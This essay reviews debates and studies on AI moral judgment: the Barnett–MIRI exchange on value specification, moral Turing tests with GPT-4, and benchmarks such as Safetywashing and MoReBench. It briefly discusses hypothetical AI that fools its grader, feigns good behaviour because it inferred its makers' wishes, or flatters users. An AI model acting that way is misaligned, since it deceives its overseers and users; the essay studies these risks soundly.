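GPT-4 seemed to have made the first of these jobs much easier. Anyone could describe an outcome and ask GPT-4 whether it was good. It answered in plain words, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as good as an average person's. He did not expect near-future models to flood the room when asked to fill a cauldron. He thought the complexity of human values showed only that machines must learn them from data, because nobody can write them out by hand.

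Barnett also suggested using such a function to train other systems. Developers could ask a capable model to grade the results of a system's actions, and train that system to get good grades. He put the chance that this general strategy would work to his satisfaction at over 50 per cent, provided someone solved the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal it is trained on. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that this proviso sounded like the whole problem. He also worried that a system that wanted whatever the grader would approve of would write any text it found that fooled the grader into giving top marks to something harmful.

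Bensinger's 2013 essay supports Barnett on a point that Barnett made little of. Bensinger warned that people might learn to build "a decent artificial programmer" before "an excellent artificial ethicist", because it is easy to reward a machine for being smarter and hard to reward it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. When GPT-4 was released, it was both a decent programmer and a decent ethicist, and human ratings had helped with both. This doesn't show that it was on the way to being an *excellent* ethicist, since ratings reward answers that people approve of, including wrong ones.

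### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In 1996 he had also thought a superintelligence would be ethical. He distinguished getting something into a machine's predictions from getting it into its preferences, a distinction he linked to Hume. On this view, GPT-4's moral answers were progress on prediction, which had never been the main obstacle, so they gave people no reason to be more hopeful about shaping a machine's preferences.

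Yudkowsky thinks the complexity of values matters because it makes preferences harder to instil. Complexity can be measured in bits, each of which is a yes-or-no choice. One bit picks between two goals, while 100 bits pick one goal out of about 10³⁰. An unreliable method of instilling goals is much more likely to instil the wrong one in the second case.

Barnett agreed with a commenter who took his answer to mean that the target had become small again. A programmer could now write, in effect, "ask GPT what's good", which takes very few bits. Another participant replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. The comparison understates GPT-4's usefulness, because a program can consult GPT-4 constantly and give it the details of every decision. But the reply does show that a short description of good judgment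 doesn't make anything act on it.

Another commenter noted that better understanding also makes *every* goal easier to specify. A machine that clearly understands human welfare probably understands just as clearly what will please its raters, and training might give it either goal.

Bensinger expected it to be harder to give a machine the right preferences than accurate beliefs. He argued that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because a defect in reasoning that spoils its chemistry will probably spoil its economics too. Not caring about human welfare needn't make it worse at either. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training penalises. If half the training examples penalise bad conduct, the machine comes under as much pressure to behave well as to get its facts right. This is a good objection as long as the developers can tell good conduct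 from bad. Bensinger replied that a machine with some other goal might behave well only because it had worked out that its makers wanted it to, and training would then have nothing to correct.

Several people also asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Nobody could point to a measurement that would settle this. Vojta Kovařík, who mostly agreed with MIRI about the history, granted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the real problem was making powerful systems care *robustly*, so that they don't stop caring under pressure or turn out to have wanted only approval all along. His view is more careful than the claim that models merely predict, and accepting it means giving up the idea that understanding and caring are always easy to tell apart.

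### Which values did MIRI mean?

Soares objected that ordinary moral questions test the wrong thing. If Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, it is easy to know that you should call an ambulance. He said the hard part is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the results would still be good if something far more capable than us pursued those concepts as hard as it could. He did not think ordinary people could do this directly, so he wasn't impressed that GPT-4 could match them.

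One commenter suggested that Barnett and MIRI defined human values differently. In this reading, Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI meant something closer to what Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for much longer. GPT-4 can supply the first, but working out the second would require new moral ideas, and the commenter thought this would be about as hard as original science.

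Barnett suspected that MIRI was raising the standard after the fact, and he had a strong case on the burning building example. The essay containing that example is about "all the judgments you would make", which seem to be the judgments of an actual, ordinary person. He also pointed to Arbital pages about an AI limited to particular tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such an AI would need only part of human morality, but one page still described building it as "insanely difficult", down from "impossibly difficult". GPT-4 looks like progress on communicating such a task.

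Another passage he quotes supports his case less. It describes a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return people's true values "in all [their] glory". According to the passage, this function would probably solve the whole problem, but it would have to do far more than give a sensible verdict on Alice's tyre.

Soares did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Checking this prediction would be a better test than most moral quizzes, because a model couldn't pass by repeating what MIRI had written. Soares considered the task only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

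He also recalled a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 with people from an AI company, who suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He told them that such questions would be no harder for a model than any others. If his memory is right, GPT-4's answers did not surprise him. But GPT-3 was already more than a year old by then, and Delphi may already have been online, so the conversation is weak evidence of what MIRI expected in 2007 or 2017.

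### When language understanding was supposed to arrive

One of Barnett's footnotes bears on the necessity claim more than anything else in the dispute. He guessed that MIRI had thought specifying objectives was hard partly because it expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general intelligence, when it would be too late to use that understanding to make them safe.

In support, Barnett quoted Bensinger, of MIRI, acknowledging that neither he nor Yudkowsky had foreseen machines handling language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before they could match humans in general science. Bensinger wrote this in April 2023, six months before Barnett's post, apparently in a comment on Barnett's page of short posts. He quoted it again in his long reply in October. In the same passage he called the development "an update to some of our models of AI", but denied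 that it made alignment look easy, because MIRI's case had never depended on machines being bad at language.

Failing to predict that something will come early is different from predicting that it will come late, but there is some evidence of the second. In an old comment thread, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett thought this gave his guess some support. Others replied that the remark was about how quickly superintelligence would follow, and had nothing to do with alignment. They are probably right about its purpose, but anyone who believes the remark will expect fluent moral conversation only when general intelligence is close. Yudkowsky also said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had visualised.

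MIRI's writers seem to have expected that moral judgment would not arrive before general intelligence, but they did not say it was impossible without general intelligence. Someone with that expectation would still plan as if it were impossible, since they would foresee no useful period in which machines could judge morally but were not yet dangerous.

Bensinger's argument about the seed assumes that a machine learns to understand "be good" only after its goals are fixed, so its makers can't rely on that understanding when they choose the goals. GPT-4 acquired the understanding while people could still switch it off, retrain it or use it to grade other systems. One commenter described this as a shift from machines that would work out human values after they were built to machines built from parts that already represent those values. This doesn't solve the problem of getting a machine to care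 about human values, but it removes one reason to think people would have to solve it without a machine that understands them.

Another commenter concluded that the surprise was how fluently a system clearly below human level could use language and how much it could recall, since many people had expected this only at human level. Given those abilities, the commenter thought its ability to tell moral from immoral actions needed no further explanation. This conclusion fits the evidence well. Moral judgment in the broad sense came with language and general knowledge, while the same system was still poor at original science.

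A defender of the necessity claim can answer that GPT-4 was already generally intelligent, so language and moral judgment did arrive with general intelligence. One participant in the discussion called GPT-4 about as close to general intelligence as we will ever get, since its superhuman and subhuman abilities averaged out to roughly a typical person's. But this answer makes the claim much less interesting, because it counts a system that couldn't match humans in science as generally intelligent.

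AI systems also gained great abilities fairly soon after language. By 2026 they were settling well-known open problems in mathematics, so Yudkowsky's expectation that such abilities would soon follow language has proved more accurate than the expectation that language would come late.

### Who changed their mind

MIRI can fairly say that whether an AI would care about human values was always central to its argument. Soares warns in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." MIRI made the same point in its technical agenda, observing that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without coming to find contraceptives abhorrent. Barnett can fairly reply that MIRI also presented specifying values as a serious difficulty, using examples that GPT-4 handles easily,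 and that its critics were reasonable to notice this.

Both sides have since changed their positions slightly. After Barnett explained that he meant an explicit function people could use, Bensinger said he now saw why this differed from a machine merely being good at language. He still didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. He also said MIRI should have been more explicit about how hard it is to get a trained system to adopt the intended goal.

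Yudkowsky saw a small reason for hope in the possibility that language models would end up at the centre of AI, because people might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of a machine's thinking. He thought this mattered much less than the bad news that AI had come from deep learning, whose workings are opaque. He also thought it unwise to use a model's predictions of what people say about morality to control a superintelligence. When Barnett discussed the May 2024 note, Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify some approaches, but said they would still be too hard because nobody knew how to direct an AI towards any chosen goal.

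Barnett has kept his thesis but stated it more carefully. He warned at the top of his post that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AIs wouldn't understand human values. He later explained that his main point was that developers now have a representation of these values that is easy to obtain and use, not that the values are simple.

Further moral answers seem unlikely to settle the dispute between them. When Bensinger asked Soares which alignment results would impress him, Soares gave the example of researchers understanding models well enough to predict the next one's abilities and quirks before running it.

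## How people judge the morality of machines

In 2000, when no machine could hold a sensible conversation about ethics, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Turing's imitation game. Philosophers disagree about what makes acts right, so an examiner has no agreed answers for marking a machine's moral opinions. The moral Turing test avoids this problem by comparing the machine with a person. An interrogator talks to both only about morality. If interrogators do no better than chance at telling which is which, the machine counts as a moral agent by this standard.

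Allen and his colleagues saw that a machine might fail by being too good, because an interrogator would soon suspect a player who never made excuses. So they also suggested a comparative test, in which judges read what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed, and say whether either is less moral. The machine passes unless the judges think it is the less moral one. It doesn't have to pretend to be human, so even a machine that refuses to lie can pass.

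Both tests measure moral performance as the judges see it. A swindler would do well in conversation because he knows what honest people say. A decent machine could fail by holding an unpopular opinion. For example, many judges in 1750 would have marked down a machine that condemned slavery.

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to basing a moral test on imitation at all. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning, and doing as well as a person is a low standard for a machine that could do better. They propose verification instead, where engineers build a system that represents norms explicitly and uses them to make decisions, so that other people can check how it decides.

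This is a good standard for a hospital robot with a limited job, and MedEthEx would have met it. A language model would fail it however well it behaved, because nobody can work out its norms by inspecting its billions of parameters. People would fail it too. We judge a nurse's character by what she says and does over several years, which is a behavioural test, though much longer than any that experimenters have given a machine.

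### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) knew of no one who had systematically run either version before their study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They used ten short scenarios. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

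Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first attempt. Its answers were much longer than the students' until the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. They then averaged 405 characters, compared with the students' 324.

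The chosen student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent person and stolen from someone hard-working to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

A representative sample of 286 American adults then read the pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of the answers. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could say they had no preference. The machine's lead on a question is the number of pairs in which a participant chose the machine's answer minus the number in which they chose the student's.

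| Question | Machine's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Agree with more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

The other two questions, about bias and emotion, showed no clear difference. A lead of 3 could mean that someone preferred the machine on six pairs, the student on three, and neither on the last. On virtue, the lead amounts to about one pair in ten. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect overall, but their statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards the machine, and most leaned only a little.

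Afterwards, the researchers asked who had written the answers, and only seven participants suggested a machine. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. A typical participant got seven out of ten right, and 80 per cent got more than half, although the researchers had predicted that people could only guess. GPT-4 therefore failed the original moral Turing test and passed the comparative one, the possibility that had worried Allen and his colleagues.

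Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality, but the results fit this explanation rather poorly. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on moral wrongs than on breaches of convention, but were slightly better at identifying them on breaches of convention. If quality had been the main clue, we would expect the reverse. When asked how they could tell, 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. People aren't always right about their own reasons, but each GPT-4 answer was a quarter longer than the human answer beside it and read like GPT-4's nine others, so it would not be hard to spot.

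### The newspaper ethicist

First-year students are not a very strong comparison, even after two raters have picked out the best of them. In a 2025 journal article, Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray used a stronger one, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In one, 501 people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments slightly higher than those of other people. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. They rated the advice of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American quotes the researchers'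 conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), an earlier study, compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's and found no significant difference in how useful people thought it was. The judges included people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions. Appiah didn't clearly win in either study, but the two results don't establish that GPT-4o had overtaken him, because the questions and judges differed and the margin in the later study was small.

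### What a preference for the machine's answer shows

These experiments are good evidence about moral performance. Most readers thought single written answers from a 2023 or 2024 language model were at least as good as a person's, including a professional's. The experiments are also evidence about influence, because people are more likely to act on an answer they find trustworthy. Aharoni and colleagues call their result an alarm bell for this reason.

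Whether the advice was right is a separate question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult, and he doubted that crowd ratings are a good way to judge the answers. If a woman asks whether she may stay away from her estranged father's funeral, for example, most strangers might give the best advice a low rating on a quick reading, while she would come to see the point of it a year later. Patients likewise often prefer a doctor with a kind manner to one who makes better diagnoses, although with diagnoses someone can eventually check who was right.

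Many of the verdicts in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment were obvious. People already know that armed robbery is wrong, so when they preferred GPT-4's answer on the robbery, they were preferring its explanation. They may have preferred it because it gave better reasons or because it sounded better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, attributes the preference to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. One way to try would be to have an editor rewrite both answers in the same style. Another would be to attach polished reasons to an obviously bad verdict and see how many people still preferred that answer.

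Ratings of single answers also can't detect faults that appear only across several answers. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier describes two such faults. Language models favoured doing nothing over acting even more than people did. They also leaned towards one of the answers "yes" and "no", a bias people did not share. A model with that bias might give a man different advice if he asked whether to keep a lost wallet than if he asked whether to hand it in. Either answer could look thoughtful to a rater who saw only that one. Maier warns that a model's advice isn't sounder just because people slightly prefer it to an expert ethicist's.

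More strangely, the table shows that after reading a paragraph about a robbery, people judged which of two writers was the better *person*, and on average they chose the machine. This inference has some basis when the writers are human, because someone who explains carefully how a crime affects its victim has at least thought about the victim, and people who think about others often care about them. But a language model can produce the same paragraph because it has learned what such paragraphs look like. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. GPT-4's answers would look much the same if it were like a psychopath, though this doesn't show that it is.

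The participants preferred the machine's answers but still didn't think well of machines. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.4 on average, and the chance that a computer could ever surpass people in moral intelligence at 2.6. In other experiments, people have trusted a human adviser more than a machine that gave identical advice. *A moral Turing test* and *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* also report that agreement and trust depend partly on where people are told, or believe, the advice comes from. A blind comparison removes this prejudice by design, but most people who consult a chatbot know they are doing so.

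### Tom and OmegaAI

Aharoni's participants inferred a writer's character from moral answers. Myers and Everett asked whether people would infer character from intelligence alone. They ran four pilot studies and five main studies with 3,895 people, mostly British. They preregistered all nine, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not later choose whichever analysis gave the most favorable result.

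In Study 1a, each participant read a short description of either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. According to the description, experts had tested Tom or OmegaAI and found an extremely high or very low level of one trait, either intelligence or morality. Participants had to assume that the tests were correct. They then rated Tom or OmegaAI from 1 to 7 on intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and danger.

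People who read about high intelligence expected more morality. The size of this effect, as partial eta squared, was 0.11. The measure is a share of the variation in people's ratings:

partial eta squared = variation due to the description ÷ (variation due to the description + unexplained variation)

By this measure, the word "high" or "low" before "intelligence" accounted for 11 per cent (0.11) of the variation. The rest came from other differences between participants, mostly disagreement between people who read the same text. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

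People also inferred intelligence from morality, with an effect of 0.15. They judged an immoral man to be considerably less intelligent than an equally immoral machine.

In Study 1b, participants rated the morality of either Tom or OmegaAI twice, first when the agent had very little intelligence and again after it became superhumanly intelligent. Tom gained his intelligence from a new pill, and OmegaAI from a breakthrough in machine learning. Tom's morality rating rose by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, while OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

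### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Participants who gave a higher rating for morality might have meant that a cleverer machine would know more about right and wrong, or that it would care more. In the remaining studies, Myers and Everett separated the two. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals Tom or OmegaAI had. This is instrumental intelligence, which, according to the orthogonality thesis, can go with almost any goal.

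They define moral competence as the average of three ratings: how much the agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict morally good and bad outcomes, and how well it can explain why an act was right or wrong. This is closer to moral knowledge than to basing answers on the morally relevant considerations. They measure moral motivation by averaging ratings of how concerned the agent is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is.

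In Study 2a, describing a machine as highly intelligent had an effect of 0.50 on its expected competence, meaning that the description accounted for half of the variation by the measure above. That is very large for this kind of experiment. The effect on expected motivation was 0.16, which is much smaller but still large by the rule of thumb.

Study 2b used the breakthroughs again. Expected competence rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Expected motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Myers and Everett report these changes in motivation as *d* = 0.56 and *d* = 1.07, where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 71 per cent of people would have expected the cleverer Tom to be better motivated than before, and about 86 per cent would have expected the same of the cleverer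 OmegaAI.

Machines' ratings may rise more with intelligence than people's because they start lower, rather than because people have a special faith in intelligent machines. Most people know someone of very low intelligence who is kind, whereas a machine of very low intelligence presumably isn't motivated to do anything for anyone. Study 2a fits this explanation, since people there credited Tom with stronger moral motivation than OmegaAI overall.

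The gap between man and machine also disappeared in Study 3, where participants rated directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, on a slider from −50 to 50. They expected motivation to rise about equally for OmegaAI (*d* = 0.92) and Tom (*d* = 0.89), and competence to rise more than motivation for both. Participants in this study said outright that becoming more intelligent would make the agent care more, whereas ratings taken before and after a change might reflect only a vague association between good qualities.

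### More trust, and sometimes more fear

People generally trusted the more intelligent AI more. In Study 2b, the breakthrough raised trust in OmegaAI a lot (*d* = 1.05) and had no clear effect on trust in Tom. In Study 2a, participants trusted a highly intelligent AI as much as they trusted Tom. Making OmegaAI more moral increased trust more than making it more intelligent did.

In Study 3, people who expected a bigger rise in moral motivation also expected a bigger rise in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same rise in motivation, those who expected more moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. This makes sense if they were thinking of someone like the swindler, who is more of a threat because he knows what other people think is right.

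The results on danger are much less tidy.

| Study | Effect of intelligence on danger from the AI | Effect on danger from the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | Less |
| 1b | None | More |
| 2a | None | None |
| 2b | Slightly less | More |
| 3 | More | More |

The "slightly less" result in Study 2b is weak evidence, because Myers and Everett found that the data fit an effect and no effect about equally well. In three of the pilot studies, people thought a more intelligent AI was more moral but also more dangerous.

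Myers and Everett's explanation is that a cleverer machine could do more harm, but people also expect it to have better motives, and the balance between these two effects varies with the wording of the experiment. Study 3 gives this some support, because people who expected a bigger improvement in motives expected a smaller rise in danger, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Participants trusted OmegaAI more but often feared it as much as before, or more, so they did not simply believe that cleverer machines are safer.

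### What two short paragraphs about OmegaAI can establish

OmegaAI is fictional, and participants knew it only from a few sentences of description. People who have used a chatbot for a year might rely much less on its reputation for intelligence and more on how it has treated them. Or they might rely on cues that have little to do with either. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow a machine's ethical recommendations depends on how intelligent it seems, and that its voice can affect this.

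In the before-and-after studies, people read that exactly one thing about Tom had changed and then answered the same questions again, so they may have felt that the researchers wanted a different answer. Studies 1a and 2a avoided this problem by showing each person only one description, and still found the same basic effect. That is a good reason to think the effect is real, at least in Britain. These data don't show whether people in Japan or Nigeria would answer similarly.

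Myers and Everett consider whether the whole pattern is a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others. They argue against it partly because raising morality increased perceived intelligence more than raising intelligence increased perceived morality. In Study 1b this is true of Tom, but for OmegaAI the two effects were about equal, which is roughly what a halo effect would produce. Their better argument is that people distinguished between traits, expecting intelligence to improve competence much more than motivation. A halo effect should also have made the AI seem less dangerous.

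In an earlier study by other researchers, people thought humans with technologically enhanced minds were *less* moral. Myers and Everett, who mention the study, suggest that enhancing a human brain seems unnatural in a way that improving an AI does not. But Tom became superhuman by taking a pill, and his morality rating went up slightly, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

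The studies don't show that people fully accept the sufficiency or motivation claims. Someone can think that intelligence makes good motives more likely without thinking it guarantees them. Myers and Everett also didn't test the necessity claim. They suggest that a future experiment vary intelligence and morality together, which would help show whether people think a machine must be intelligent to be moral.

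### Which half of the inference is reasonable

It is fairly safe to infer that an intelligent machine has moral knowledge. A machine that is good at achieving goals among people needs to predict what will offend, hurt or please them, and a machine that can do this will know a lot about what they consider right and wrong. Myers and Everett accept this, so their participants seem to have been sensible on this half of the question.

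Inferring good motives is harder to defend. Participants in Studies 2a, 2b and 3 had read that intelligence meant only skill at reaching goals, whatever those goals were. A burglar can get better at opening locks without caring more about the people he robs. Participants might have assumed that a company capable of building OmegaAI would also have trained it to behave well, a reasonable guess about a real product. Myers and Everett thought this unlikely, because in the studies with breakthroughs only the machine's intelligence changed.

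Some of the effect on motivation may be about ability. One of the three questions asked how fair the agent was and mentioned being unbiased and impartial. A clumsy machine that sorts job applications might reject good candidates at random, and a better one would treat them more fairly without caring about them at all. A participant thinking of this could correctly rate the cleverer machine as fairer, which would raise its motivation score. If scores also rose on the question about motivation to help others, this can't easily explain that rise. Separate results for each question would show how much of the effect remains.

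People can make a mistaken inference about motives and still be right about today's chatbots, because developers have trained them to behave well. Myers and Everett think this makes the inference risky. If voters and politicians believe that smarter machines become kinder by themselves, they will see less need for the training and testing that made the belief look true. Myers and Everett call this a "self-undermining prophecy", and companies could bring this about just by advertising how intelligent their models are.

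## Whether moral ability rises with general ability in language models

Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent machine to know more about right and wrong and to care more about it. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether language models that do well on tests of other abilities also do well on moral tests. Their results range from a very strong positive correlation to a clearly negative one, and much of the difference comes from what they chose to measure.

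### Moral knowledge and moral conduct in 2024

Companies sometimes cite good scores on ethical tests as evidence that their models are safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many such tests simply measure how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including maths problems, medical exam questions and a successor to the Winograd schemas, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results on the twelve tests.

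Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are the same, −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no tendency either way. Higher scores meant safer models on every safety test, so a negative correlation means that the more capable models tended to behave worse.

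| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices while playing text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The correlation for ETHICS is very high. For comparison, the maths sections of the two main American college admission tests correlate at 81.5 per cent, and the twelve ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. ETHICS measures moral knowledge, and models that had learned more about other subjects had usually learned more about morality too.

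Part of the relationship between moral and general ability may arise because weaker models have trouble following a test's instructions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes giving language models the Moral Machine experiment's dilemmas about self-driving cars. A small model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, did badly partly because it couldn't consistently follow the instructions. Such a model would score low on almost any moral test, however good its moral sense. The weakest model that Ren and colleagues list has only half a billion parameters and may well have had the same trouble.

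Incompetence could also help to explain the negative figures. To flatter a user, a model has to work out what the user wants to hear, and a very weak model may fail to. It would then be less sycophantic, but we would hardly call it more honest. Scores on MACHIAVELLI also differed little between models. The figures still count against the hope that better conduct comes automatically with greater ability, but for these reasons they don't show that greater ability makes conduct worse.

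Ren and colleagues list the claim that smarter AIs will be more moral among several "dubious intuitive arguments". They are almost as wary of their own suggestion that scores correlate with capability on tests of knowledge but not on tests of conduct, and they recommend measuring the correlation for each new test instead of guessing. Their results are now dated, since the most capable models they list were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, and developers have worked on sycophancy since then.

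### Fourteen strong models on MoReBench

In October 2025, Chiu, Lee and colleagues published *MoReBench*, a benchmark that produced very different results. It grades how models reason about a dilemma rather than which side they take. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI that distributes medical supplies must decide whether to give away tests for a disease or charge a little for them to pay for better tests later. One criterion is that the answer offers steps the AI could take next.

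Each criterion has a weight. Good features have weights from +1 to +3, and faults have weights from −1 to −3. An answer gets credit for including a good feature or avoiding a fault:

score = 100 × (weight of the criteria that earn credit ÷ weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose an answer earns 3 points for mentioning the patients and 3 for not recommending anything illegal, but misses the 2 points for suggesting a next step. It gets 6 of 8 points, or 75 out of 100. An empty answer would still get about 10 on average, because it would avoid all the faults.

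A language model, GPT-oss-120b, did the marking and agreed with a human expert's marks about as well as a second expert did (77 against 75, where 100 is perfect agreement). Chiu and colleagues then compared the scores of 14 models with their results on a maths contest, a programming test, a very hard general exam and a ranking based on users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.429 for the models' final answers (−11.5 to 42.9 per cent on the scale in the table above), and from −0.245 to 0.216 for the reasoning they wrote before answering. Chiu and colleagues concluded that these other tests can't predict moral reasoning to any large extent.

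### Why the correlations are so different

All 14 models were strong by the standards of 2025, and this alone can make a correlation shrink. Among adults in general, height makes a big difference to how well someone plays basketball, but among professionals it makes much less, because nearly all of them are tall. If the relationship between two things is a straight line with even scatter around it, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

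*r* in the narrow group = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the wide group, and *u* is the spread of ability in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one. If *r* is 0.82, as for ETHICS, and the abilities of the strong models are spread a third as widely, the correlation falls to 0.43, almost exactly the highest figure for MoReBench. I guessed the ratio of one third rather than measuring it, so the match is weak evidence, but it shows that the two results could be compatible.

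Fourteen models are also very few. Even the highest correlation, 0.429, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.78.

Half of the reported correlations use a length-adjusted score, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the number of characters. The models' answers differed about threefold in length but much less in quality, so the adjusted score mostly rewards brevity. Claude Sonnet 4's final answers had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4, and the highest adjusted score.

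The scores for written reasoning have a different problem, because some companies release only a summary of the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its summarised reasoning and 74.3 on its final answers. Chiu and colleagues contrast its poor moral logic with its success in maths and programming competitions, and suggest that logical skill in those fields may not carry over to moral reasoning. But they based the low mark for moral logic on the summaries. On the same criteria, its final answers scored 67.5, above the average of 64.9.

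They also report that the smallest model in a family often gave the best final answers, but their table shows this for only one family out of five. In the other four, the largest model scored 0.9 to 2.6 points higher than the smallest, although a middle-sized one sometimes beat both. Moral ability may therefore be weakly related to general ability even among strong models. Testing some weak models as well would be a better way to find out whether the two are related.

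### Seven models and the philosophers' lists

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that MoReBench had been unfair to the models, because the philosophers had listed what a good answer should contain while the models had to write the answer. So they gave the models the philosophers' task. Each model listed its own criteria for 100 of the benchmark's dilemmas, and GPT-oss-120b decided whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's list.

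| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its list | Score for its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The four models at the bottom have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the others at most things. Their open answers scored about 15 points lower on average. This suggests that Chiu and colleagues found so little relationship partly because they tested only strong models.

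However, size does not fully explain the scores. Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than three of those four models but newer, scored 69.7 for its open answers on all 500 public dilemmas, close to GPT-5.4's 70.2 and well above Claude Sonnet 4's 63.4. Better training in how to set out an answer may have helped Gemma more than any gain in general ability.

For the lists, the gap between strong and weak models shrinks to about 3 points, and Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, does slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of the relevant considerations. They distinguish this from organising the considerations into a coherent answer, which the lists don't test.

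### How far to trust the automated judge

The judge answered only yes or no, and each list was supposed to contain at least 20 criteria. Many of these were general enough to resemble almost any point a philosopher might make. An easy check would be to show the judge a list that the model had written for a different dilemma, and count how often it still said yes. Zhu and Lazar report no such check, and the result could matter a great deal:

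reported coverage = true coverage + (1 − true coverage) × rate of false yeses

The reported figures would be right if the judge never marked a missing point as present. If it did so for 70 per cent of missing points, true coverage would be about 63 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 37 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a gap of 26 points rather than the reported 8. As with the chess and Winograd tests, we can infer little from a pass until we know how often a system without the ability would also pass.

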